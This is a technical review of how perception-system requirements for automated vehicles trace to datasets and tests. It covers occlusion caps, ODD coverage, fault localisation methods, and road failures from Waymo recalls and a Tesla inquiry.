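Some dataset properties conflict. If low sun makes up 1% of driving, a representative set of 10,000 images contains only 100 with low sun, which may be too few to test the detector in that light. Testers can collect more of them, score the condition separately and weight the result by how common the condition is, as Salay and colleagues did with crowded scenes.

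Abbaspour and colleagues also checked the documentation of three public datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. All three provide explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. nuScenes and Waymo provide no evidence of independence, which can matter a great deal. They cite a study of software that maps the road from sensor data, which found that nuScenes and Argoverse 2 have training and test recordings from the same places. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers used different places for training and testing.

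### Ten thousand images and 70% occlusion

Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate dataset requirements with three examples:

- The real-world test set must contain at least 2,200 frames.
- The training and validation sets for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class, must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated.
- For pedestrians, the dataset must include annotated samples with at most 70% occlusion.

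Such requirements are easy to check. A set of 11,000 fully annotated images passes, but a set of 9,000 fails, as does a set of 11,000 in which only 9,500 are fully annotated.

Reviewers are supposed to trace the 10,000 images to a requirement on the AI system and confirm that the number is statistically adequate for the ODD, but Abbaspour and colleagues give no calculation for this and do not name the safety requirement that the number traces to. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 10,000 in less than 17 minutes, so a single drive through one neighbourhood could satisfy the dataset requirement.

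How developers derive the number of images they need depends on whether the images are for training or testing. They can calculate the number for testing, but they can't reliably fix the number for training in advance because they have to watch the learning curve. For example, if a detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians in a given condition, and it misses 25 out of 500 independent pedestrians (5%) when tested in that condition, testers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 7%.

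With one pedestrian per frame, the 2,200 test frames would be enough for four such conditions. But at ten frames per second, they amount to 3 minutes and 40 seconds of driving, and the same few people might each appear in dozens of frames. It would be better to state the requirement as a number of different pedestrians.

Abbaspour and colleagues' study of hands-off driving includes a safety requirement from which the number of test samples can be calculated. The accuracy of the component that checks the ODD may not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas or between dry and wet roads. To estimate an accuracy near 99% to within one percentage point, testers need about 400 independent samples for each of the six combinations of area and road condition, or about 2,400 in total.

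The occlusion requirement says only that the dataset must include pedestrians who are up to 70% hidden, so a single fully visible pedestrian would satisfy it. The accompanying tests instead treat 70% as a maximum, so a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes but one who is 70.1% hidden fails. Such precision is hard to justify for road images, because annotators have to guess the size of the part they cannot see.

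The cap also excludes the people who are hardest to see, although the occluded-pedestrian case required labels even on areas where nobody is visible. How much this matters depends on how people move. If someone half a metre wide walks out from behind a van at 1.5 m/s, 30% of her is visible after only 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. But a child waiting between two parked vans may stay more than 70% hidden during the car's whole approach. A test set with the same cap would overstate the detector's recall, as would a test set without low-sun images.

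A cap can still be sensible if annotators cannot reliably label people who are barely visible. The cap then traces to label accuracy and not directly to a safety requirement. The vehicle needs another measure to protect the people the cap excludes, such as slowing down beside parked vans. The documentation should link the cap to that measure.

### SMIRK, an openly published chain

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published by Markus Borg and colleagues in 2022, documents a whole chain from hazard to data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. A radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. The ODD is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues published the code, data and safety case for others to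 reuse.

The chain has five levels:

1. Hazards: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, or it brakes when it should not.
2. Vehicle requirement: the car must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. Requirements on the learned component: it must recognise pedestrians when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.
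4. Performance requirements: for example, it must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres.
5. Data requirements: for example, the images must show every type of pedestrian in the ODD, at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at any pace from standing still to 15 km/h.

A matrix links the requirements on the component to those on the data. The 93% figure comes from AMLAS, and Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests.

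The simulator has eight pedestrian figures. For each figure, Borg and colleagues combined four speeds, seven angles and ten distances into 280 scenarios of a person crossing from the left. They added 280 scenarios of a person crossing from the right and 56 of a person walking along the road, which makes 616 per figure and 4,928 for all eight. In another 100 scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road, to test whether the car brakes for objects that are not people.

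Because the links are public, readers can look for gaps:

- The data requirements include pedestrians standing still, but the slowest speed in the scenarios is 1 m/s. Borg and colleagues themselves mention stationary pedestrians as a known difficulty for some systems.
- The images must include partly hidden pedestrians, but the ODD contains no objects for them to stand behind.
- One performance requirement limits misses within five consecutive images. According to the matrix, it has nothing to do with the data requirements, yet testers cannot check it on unconnected images. The SMIRK data do contain sequences, but no requirement ensures this.
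- The requirement for both positive and negative examples is missing from the matrix. Borg and colleagues included it partly to pre-empt questions from safety assessors.

Separating training and test data also narrows the range of pedestrians from which the network learns. Borg and colleagues kept each figure in only one set, so that the network would not be tested on figures it had already seen. This keeps the tests independent but leaves only three figures for training, two men and one woman. The only child is in the final verification set, so the training data include no children, although the dataset as a whole covers every type of pedestrian.

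Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient for this ODD. They also report that even such a narrow ODD led to a large safety case, with 34 items of evidence and documentation, and that simulation limits the value of the negative examples in particular. These examples include pyramids crossing the road at 4 m/s, whereas real cars encounter objects such as dogs and blowing bin bags.

When Borg and colleagues published their work, ISO 21448 was still a draft and ISO/PAS 8800 was two years away. They could check whether their dataset covered the operational design domain (ODD) by simulating every combination on a short list. Researchers have since looked more closely at when a dataset covers an ODD.

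### Dividing an operational design domain into parts

Before anyone can check whether a dataset covers an ODD, the ODD has to become a list. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents an operational domain as a set of tuples, each with one value for every attribute. A pedestrian detector might need four attributes:

- Light: high sun, low sun or night
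- Weather: dry, rain or snow
- Occlusion: none, up to 35%, or more than 35%
- Age: adult or child

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, one of which is an unobstructed child against a low sun in dry weather. A test set with 500 pedestrians for each combination would need 27,000 in total. Merging rain and snow into "precipitation" reduces the total to 36 combinations and 18,000 pedestrians, but a detector that works in rain and fails in snow might then pass. Engineers should merge values only if they have evidence that the detector handles them equally well.

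In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to camera degradation. Situation coverage originally measured how many relevant situations a set of tests includes, but they use it to write requirements. They propose that experts start from a list of known causes of degradation and drop those that do not change the image. Each remaining cause gets two or three states. For example, a lens scratch can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.

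Each feasible combination of states defines a partial operational domain (POD), a bounded part of the conditions in which the car operates. Shahbeigi and colleagues attach PODs to performance requirements, so the AMLAS requirement to identify pedestrians from 50 metres before a crossing applies "under all conditions defined in" a list of PODs. This replaces a vague demand for robustness with conditions for which a team can collect images.

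They sort 22 factors into five groups and count the combinations within each group, which gives 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24, or 252 in total. The group with 108 covers what happens to a camera in use. Its six factors would allow 144 combinations, which fall to 108 if a vehicle impact always displaces the camera. The table of factors lists two more dependencies in this group, including one between scratches and obstructions. If these were strict too, only 70 combinations would remain. The number of requirements therefore depends on whether experts treat a combination as impossible or as unusual.

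A larger problem is that the five grids omit cases that combine factors from different groups, such as a degraded lens in poor light. Combining all the groups would give more than 80 million PODs. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work, and their position paper contains no experiments.

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses k-projection coverage, which avoids this combinatorial explosion by checking only combinations of k attributes at a time. With k = 2, the 54-combination example has 45 pairs of values, and nine well-chosen images can include them all. Coverage is then 100%, although five out of six full combinations are missing. If the detector fails only on partly hidden children against a low sun, those nine images may not reveal the failure.

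Software can also suggest images that would increase coverage, but people have to discard unrealistic ones, such as Sahu and Carlan's example of a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow. In two small case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks, Sahu and Carlan extended test sets with this and other methods, and networks scored worse on the extended sets. They see the lower scores as a good sign that the new images reveal weaknesses. The scores could also mean that some images were harder than anything in the ODD, so people still need to check each failure against the ODD.

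In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe (2026) plans to automate the comparison by mapping every image to a scenario. The dataset is complete if every scenario in the ODD has at least one image, and it has sufficient support if every scenario has a chosen minimum number of images. A third property is whether the distribution is unbiased. Developers could then add missing images and remove unnecessary ones. This is a doctoral project, and Rabe has not yet tested whether a network trained on a reduced dataset performs as well as one trained on the full dataset.

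Engineers still have to obtain the missing images. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) compare the ODD they want with the one that existing recordings cover, then plan trips to fill the gaps, such as trucks and trams in cities. Public map data can help them find cobbled streets, narrow junctions and tram crossings, and weather services give a rough idea of the conditions. The team can't plan for roadworks or the behaviour of other road users, such as a child stepping out from between two vans, and has to wait for these to occur.

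None of these methods resolves the objection from Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch that nobody can specify an ODD down to the pixels. Two images of the same combination may differ in the colour of a coat or of the wall behind it, and that difference may determine whether the detector finds the person.

Counting examples is still useful, because a combination with no examples is a definite gap in the dataset. But testing on even 500 random examples of a combination only bounds the average error, so a detector that misses everyone with an umbrella could still pass.

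### Where the links break in practice

Practitioners also struggle to define coverage. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. One interviewee wondered how to tell whether a dataset had "not just enough children, but also enough variety of children".

Breaking down requirements came up in every interview. The interviewees could often link a function to the accuracy it needs, but found it harder to derive requirements for data and labels. One interviewee could roughly estimate the required accuracy but not how precisely annotators had to work, because that depends on how the software uses the labels. The developers then have to translate the requirement again, and the interviewee warned that information is easily lost in the process.

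Annotators may also have to decide ambiguous cases without guidance. One interviewee gave the example of labelling whether another vehicle is in the car's own lane, which confuses annotators during a lane change or where a road has two sets of markings. Another interviewee suspected that annotators label people less accurately on rainy nights. Labels may therefore be least reliable in the situations where good examples matter most for training the detector.

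Even a precise requirement can be impossible for a supplier to meet. One interviewee described clients who specify the accuracy they want from the annotations and then send images on which nobody could achieve it. The requirement may be fully traceable in the client's documents, but it was written without regard to the data. Tracing upwards is also difficult, because when a function misses its target, engineers may find that every module works on its own but the combination does not.

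More recent interviews show that working links can become outdated. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" for the build-up of incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements. A team may retrain a network without updating the description, so the documents no longer match what the system does. A backlog forms if updates arrive faster than testers can check them. Different countries' rules create further versions to maintain.

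Saeeda and Abraham also blame divided ownership, with data, safety and requirements teams each responsible for part of the chain. They recommend a register of overdue checks and shared versions of requirements, data and models. Their study is good evidence that practitioners recognise these problems, but it doesn't measure how common or costly they are. Some of its categories also have little support. For example, they illustrate delays in repeating verification with a remark about a future move to quantum computers.

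A change of camera is a more immediate example. One of SMIRK's data requirements is that every image be representative of what the car's own sensors capture. If a manufacturer switches to a camera with a different resolution, its old images may no longer meet such a requirement. They would still pass a check for 10,000 fully annotated images, so no one would notice the problem without tracing the link from the camera's specification to the dataset.

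## Tracing a failure on the road back to its cause

Suppose a car facing a low sun drives through a crossing without braking, and a pedestrian jumps back onto the kerb. The car's self-monitoring finds no fault. Before the manufacturer can learn from this near miss, someone has to notice it. Engineers then have to trace the car's behaviour back to the module whose error mattered, and from there to a requirement that the module violated or one that was missing.

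### The four scenario areas and field monitoring

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| Area | Known | Hazardous | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | The car stops for a pedestrian in ordinary light |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | The detector misses pedestrians against a low sun, and the team has test images of this |
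| 3 | No | Yes | The detector has the same weakness, but nobody has found it yet |
| 4 | No | No | The network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that requires a stop |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and an effective remedy moves it to area 1.

Testing before release cannot find every unknown hazardous scenario (area 3). Suppose a dangerous combination of conditions occurs once per million kilometres on average. A test programme of a million kilometres has a 37% chance of never encountering it, but a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 40 kilometres a day will encounter it about four times a day. ISO therefore requires manufacturers to plan field monitoring before release and to evaluate and resolve the safety problems they find during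 operation.

Roads also change during a vehicle's life. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends tracking leading safety indicators and adjusting the driving system when the indicators suggest it is no longer safe enough.

A car cannot report a pedestrian it did not detect, so near misses are easy to overlook. The manufacturer needs a second source of information, such as a driver who brakes or a different sensor. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that comparing two driving systems of different design can reveal a disagreement but not which system is wrong, because neither provides the ground truth. The disagreement is still a good reason to save the recording for a person to examine.

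Fu and colleagues found such discrepancies by watching more than ten hours of public road-test videos and comparing the street with the surroundings shown on the car's screen. In one recording, a traffic-light pole was missing from the screen. In another case, the car failed to predict that a pedestrian would cross, and the driver took over. The perception software had detected and tracked the pedestrian correctly, so retraining the detector would not have fixed the failure.

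### How an early error spreads or disappears

Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, explain why the module that misbehaves may not be the faulty one. A small error early in the chain may become visible only several stages later. Each module also runs hundreds or thousands of times per scenario, and its outputs affect what the sensors record next. If the car brakes late, for example, it is closer to the pedestrian in the next image, so the detector's later results depend partly on the planner's earlier outputs.

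A bug in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, shows how an error spreads. A car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle although there was enough room. An engineer who started with the planner would have found a cautious but reasonable decision, because the prediction module had predicted that the other vehicle might get in the way. Within that module, a filter had removed the correct prediction, and a later step had selected a wrong one from those left.

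Some detection errors have no effect on how the car drives. If the car is already braking for a vehicle ahead, a missed pedestrian may make no difference, and a tracker can bridge a short gap in detection. The weakness remains in the detector, however, and can cause a failure in a scenario where nothing compensates for it. Engineers who examine only recordings of failures will underestimate how often the detector makes the same mistake.

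Blaming the first module that violates its requirements can also be a mistake. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, note that an earlier module may have passed on a subtle error that its incomplete specification did not rule out. The problem may then be the earlier module's specification, even though that module passed all its checks. The Tempe crash was similarly hard to attribute to a single module.

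### Experiments in finding the responsible module

Shaw and colleagues distinguish three levels of fault localisation. Engineers can look for the faulty module, the particular message between modules that caused the failure, or the code that produced it. Shaw and colleagues screened 2,000 search results covering January 2015 to February 2025 and found only 15 studies on debugging automated driving systems, compared with a large literature on testing them. Few of the 15 deal with failures after deployment.

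*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, which uses language models to search for the faulty module and then the faulty code within it. HINT starts with a recording of a failure and the interval in which the car violated a rule, collided or failed to complete its task. From the recording, it reconstructs the traffic scene and the output of every module. It then checks one suspect module at a time to see whether its output makes sense given its input and the surroundings. An odd output may be the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier error, a reaction that compensates for an earlier error, or irrelevant.

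HINT's second stage compares the suspected module with a description of what it was meant to do. One language-model agent reads only the design documents, and another reads only the code. Each describes a task's goal, the conditions under which it applies, its safety constraints and its assumptions. HINT then ranks the code by how far the two descriptions differ.

Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on Apollo in the CARLA driving simulator, using 63 faults they had inserted and nine real bugs from Apollo's history. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs. For seven, it ranked the faulty class (a unit of code that groups related functions) among its top five candidates, compared with five for a general coding agent. The corresponding figures for the inserted faults were 67% for HINT and 29% for the coding agent.

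Comparing the design with the code made a large difference. When Zheng and colleagues gave the language model the design and code together and asked it to pick suspicious functions directly, it ranked the faulty class in the top five for only three of the nine real bugs, even though they had told it which module to search. This is good evidence that a written description of intended behaviour helps people or software find the cause of a failure. But nine bugs is a very small sample, and a result of eight out of nine is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to almost 100%.

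HINT is less suited to gaps in the specification. Where the documents are incomplete, it infers the missing intention, and it can derive numerical limits from the failure. If nobody ever specified a safe speed beside parked vans, HINT might infer a limit and attribute the failure to the code for exceeding it. Engineers would then correct the code but might leave the gap in the specification.

The test also included no perception faults. HINT assumes a single dominant faulty module, and in the test cases the failure followed within five seconds of the behaviour that caused it. Even if HINT identified perception as the faulty module, a trained detector has no readable code for the second stage to compare with the detector's design.

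SETA is designed for chains of neural networks. It alters each test image, for example by adding fog, and checks whether each network's output remains consistent with its output for the original image. For every network, it calculates

failure contribution = system failures in which the network was inconsistent / all system failures

and then divides each result by the sum for all networks. Suppose the system fails 100 times, with the detector inconsistent in 80 cases and a classifier in 40. The detector's share of the blame is then 80/120, or 67%, and the classifier's is 33%.

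Chowdhury and D'Souza applied SETA to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects and passes some of them to five specialised classifiers. In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the classifier for speed signs 0.30 and the one for main signals 0.10. Under the formula, the scores should add up to 1, but these add up to 0.85 and those for changes in brightness add up to 1.05, so they are not reliable as shares of blame. Chowdhury and D'Souza also acknowledge that the method finds correlations, not causes, and they did not test it on faults whose location they knew.

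A more serious weakness is that the consistency rules for the detector require the objects detected in the altered image to be a subset of those detected in the original, so a detector that loses a pedestrian in fog still passes. If the system fails for some other reason, the published algorithm also faults a classifier for running on only one of the two images, even though the detector decides which classifiers run. As published, SETA could therefore pass a detector that misses an object and attribute the failure to the classifier that never received it.

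Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, compare several possible causes directly. For each one, they predict how a set of reliability tests would turn out, such as the number of recognisable points in an image or its sharpness. The software then observes the actual results and updates the probability of each cause with Bayes' rule:

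new probability of a cause ∝ old probability × probability of the observed results if that cause were present

For example, suppose glare, a damaged lens and rapid camera movement are equally likely causes at first, and the probability of the observed results is 0.6 with glare, 0.2 with a damaged lens and 0.1 with rapid camera movement. The results then raise the probability of glare from 33% to 67%.

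Han and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated spacecraft near an asteroid, with three kinds of problem: rapid movement, a damaged lens and extreme lighting. They call all three problems faults, but in ISO's terms a camera that cannot cope with extreme lighting has a functional insufficiency. All the methods they compared identified severe problems within 0.4 seconds. Only the active version, which turned the spacecraft to get more informative images, also identified the mild ones.

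A car in traffic has much less freedom to move just to diagnose a problem. The method also assumes that only one problem occurs at a time and considers only the causes on its list. If the real cause is not listed, the software may select the most similar one with high confidence, which is a serious limitation on open roads.

Simulation allows a more direct test of cause and effect. Shaw and colleagues describe how Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) used it to check whether a violation would still have happened if a module had produced a different output. For the pedestrian in front of the sun, engineers could replace the detector's output with the correct boxes and rerun the scenario. If the car then stops, better detection would have been enough to prevent the failure, though a longer tracker memory might have been enough too. Simulators don't always give the same result twice, so engineers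 have to repeat each run.

### When there is no separate perception output

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data into a planned path without a conventional chain of separate modules. Shaw and colleagues left such models out of their review because debugging them is largely the same as analysing any other neural network. Zheng and colleagues also consider them a different problem.

If the model has no separate perception output, engineers cannot tell whether it missed the pedestrian or detected her and planned badly. They cannot calculate recall, count consecutive missed frames, or check a requirement to identify pedestrians 50 metres before a crossing. They can still test the whole vehicle and trace requirements to the data, but they cannot compare what the model perceived with what was on the road. Some end-to-end models report detected objects as well as a path, but the path may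 not depend on those objects.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, recover some of this information by finding the image regions a planned path depends on. They look for regions that preserve the path when the rest of the image is hidden and change it when hidden themselves. They then measure how concentrated these regions are, on the theory that a planner is more fragile if it relies on a few small areas.

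Yang and colleagues tested this on recorded six-camera drives with three end-to-end planners, and counted a collision when the planned path crossed a recorded obstacle. Their measures reached an average AUROC of 0.77, meaning that a random case with a collision gets a higher risk score than a random case without one 77% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and simple measures of the number and position of objects gave 55% to 64%. The result held for scenes they had not used to fit the scores.

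The score helps engineers choose which recordings to examine, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the planner ignores a pedestrian, a map of the image regions it relied on shows the road, the kerb or a parked car, and an engineer still has to notice that the pedestrian is missing. Editing the pedestrian out of the image is a simpler check. If the planned path stays the same, the model was not reacting to her.

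### Three Waymo recalls and a Tesla inquiry

Public documents about failures on the road usually describe the vehicle's behaviour and the remedy but give little detail about the modules involved. In the United States, manufacturers file recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including when the remedy is a software update. These reports don't use ISO 21448's categories, so assigning a cause to one of those categories requires some interpretation.

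In May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo recalled 672 cars the following month. It reported that the software had given the pole a low damage score, which estimates the harm a collision would do, and that the map lacked a hard road edge at that point. Waymo corrected both the scoring and the map. The software must have detected something to score, so a higher detection rate alone might not have helped. The low score looks like a performance insufficiency, and the missing edge looks like a gap in the information the developers specified for the car.

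The second recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 cars that could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an inquiry a year earlier, and Waymo had counted 16 such collisions since 2022, none with injuries. Waymo had already released improved software in November 2024. The recall identifies a class of objects and a hazardous behaviour, which suggests a performance limit, but it doesn't establish where that limit lay. The perception system may have missed chains because they are thin and hard to detect, the developers may have left chains out of the classes they specified, or the planner may have treated a detected chain as harmless. These explanations call for different changes to the data or the design.

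In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because they could pass school buses that had stopped for children. The traffic rule made the stakeholder need clear. In an Atlanta incident that led to an NHTSA inquiry, the car stopped beside the bus and then drove around it, which suggests that detecting the bus was not the main problem. The car may have misread the bus's lights or stop arm, or its rules for moving off again may have been wrong. The public account therefore fits a specification gap, a performance limit or both.

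By mid-November, Waymo had installed a software update to fix the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. An incomplete diagnosis could explain the continued violations, but they don't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Restricting the ODD by time of day in this way would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause, but Waymo continued to operate.

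The Tesla inquiry resembles the low-sun example. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which a driver must supervise, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA asked whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

That question covers two weaknesses. A camera that cannot see through glare has a performance limit. If nobody required the car to detect that glare had blinded its camera and to slow down or warn the driver, the specification has a gap. If the car had to meet such a requirement and didn't, that is a second performance limit. Opening an inquiry doesn't establish which of these applies, and NHTSA had not ordered a remedy at that point.

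### Choosing a remedy

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, offer a way to connect a failure to the choice of remedy. Their framework, REAL, starts from a standard relation in requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions D about the world hold, a system that meets specification S satisfies the stakeholders' requirements R. A failure on the road is a counterexample to the claim that the system satisfies R. Engineers first check whether the failure occurred under conditions the system was meant to handle. If it did, they look for the obstacle, the condition that prevented the system from meeting the requirement, such as a pedestrian appearing too small in the image.

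They can then change any of the three parts. Changing S can mean using new training data, another model or a different way of braking. Changing R means stating the requirement more precisely, and changing D means making an assumption or a limit of the ODD explicit. The framework treats training data as part of the specification, which is broader than ISO's usage but makes it easier to compare a new dataset with a new braking rule.

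Bennaceur and colleagues tested several remedies on a simplified braking system in CARLA. The system's detector consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger braking, so the car hit them in every run of the affected scenarios.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | Its general accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but violations persisted at short distances |
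| Retraining on 50 failure examples | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Retraining on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Gentle braking from a confidence of 30%, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs |

The difference between 50 and 1,000 examples shows that "add more data" is too vague a remedy. The fourth remedy prevented most collisions without changing the network. But braking at a confidence of 30% is likely to increase needless braking, which the table doesn't count. It also wouldn't help the pedestrian in front of the sun in the earlier example, whom the detector gave a confidence of only 20%.

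The explanation for the larger detector's failure is doubtful. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, which would hardly affect whether it stops in time. If the cause lies elsewhere, a faster computer would not fix the problem. The successful retraining used simulated children and was tested in the same simulator, so real children might not benefit as much.

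The right remedy depends on what engineers find when they trace the failure:

| Finding | Suitable remedy | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The description omits the situation | Amend the specification and the requirements derived from it | Whether the data and tests have changed too |
| The requirement exists, but the data contain few examples | Add data and retrain | Whether the new network misses people whom the old one found |
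| The sensor does not capture enough information | Restrict the ODD or add another kind of sensor | Whether the car recognises the condition in time |
| The cause is unknown, or there are many rare causes | Add an independent channel | Whether both channels fail in the same conditions |

An independent channel is a second driving system with its own perception and planning. Hanselaar and colleagues explain that a simpler monitor may not be enough, because a monitor that checks the planned path against the same picture of the surroundings that the planner used cannot detect a pedestrian missing from that picture. A monitor with its own perception can, but it may also detect objects that don't exist. If each of two monitors causes one false stop in 100 hours, at different times, the car stops needlessly every 50 hours. Stopping can be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing or in the fast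 lane of a motorway.

Their design, the Safety Shell, uses several channels that can each continue the journey. It checks every channel's planned path against every channel's picture of the surroundings, which makes nine checks for three channels. For each check, it adds up the probability of every harmful event multiplied by its severity. Three rules then determine which channel drives:

1. Use the preferred channel if safety and comfort allow it.
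2. If the current channel's path is predicted to become dangerous, switch to a safe channel that is sufficiently preferred.
3. If danger is immediate and no channel has a safe path, carry out an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose the first channel misses a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and the second detects her. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 16 metres to brake at 6 m/s², so the Safety Shell has about 1.7 seconds before it must start an emergency stop. During that time, the first channel may still detect her, or the Safety Shell can switch to the second channel, whose trajectory already slows the car smoothly. If the second channel's detection is false, the car may be able to change lanes and continue instead of stopping.

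In numerical simulations, Hanselaar and colleagues found that the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time. Fu and colleagues provide some support from an experiment that ran three real driving programs in the same simulated scenario. Switching to another program at the right moment could avoid a weakness in the first, even if the other program was less advanced overall. However, the programs did not control the simulated car in that experiment. A second channel also offers little protection if both channels rely on cameras facing the same low sun.

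Once a manufacturer recognises a dangerous pattern, it can lower its cars' maximum speed or keep them off certain roads before it has fully diagnosed the cause. It can lift the restriction after the repair. Retraining and changes to the specification depend more on the diagnosis, because engineers have to know which images or which rule to add.

The team also has to record the repair in the documents. If it adds 1,000 images of children to the training set without linking them to a requirement, the detector may improve and the failure may stop. But a year later, someone who wants a smaller dataset could remove those images without knowing why they were added.
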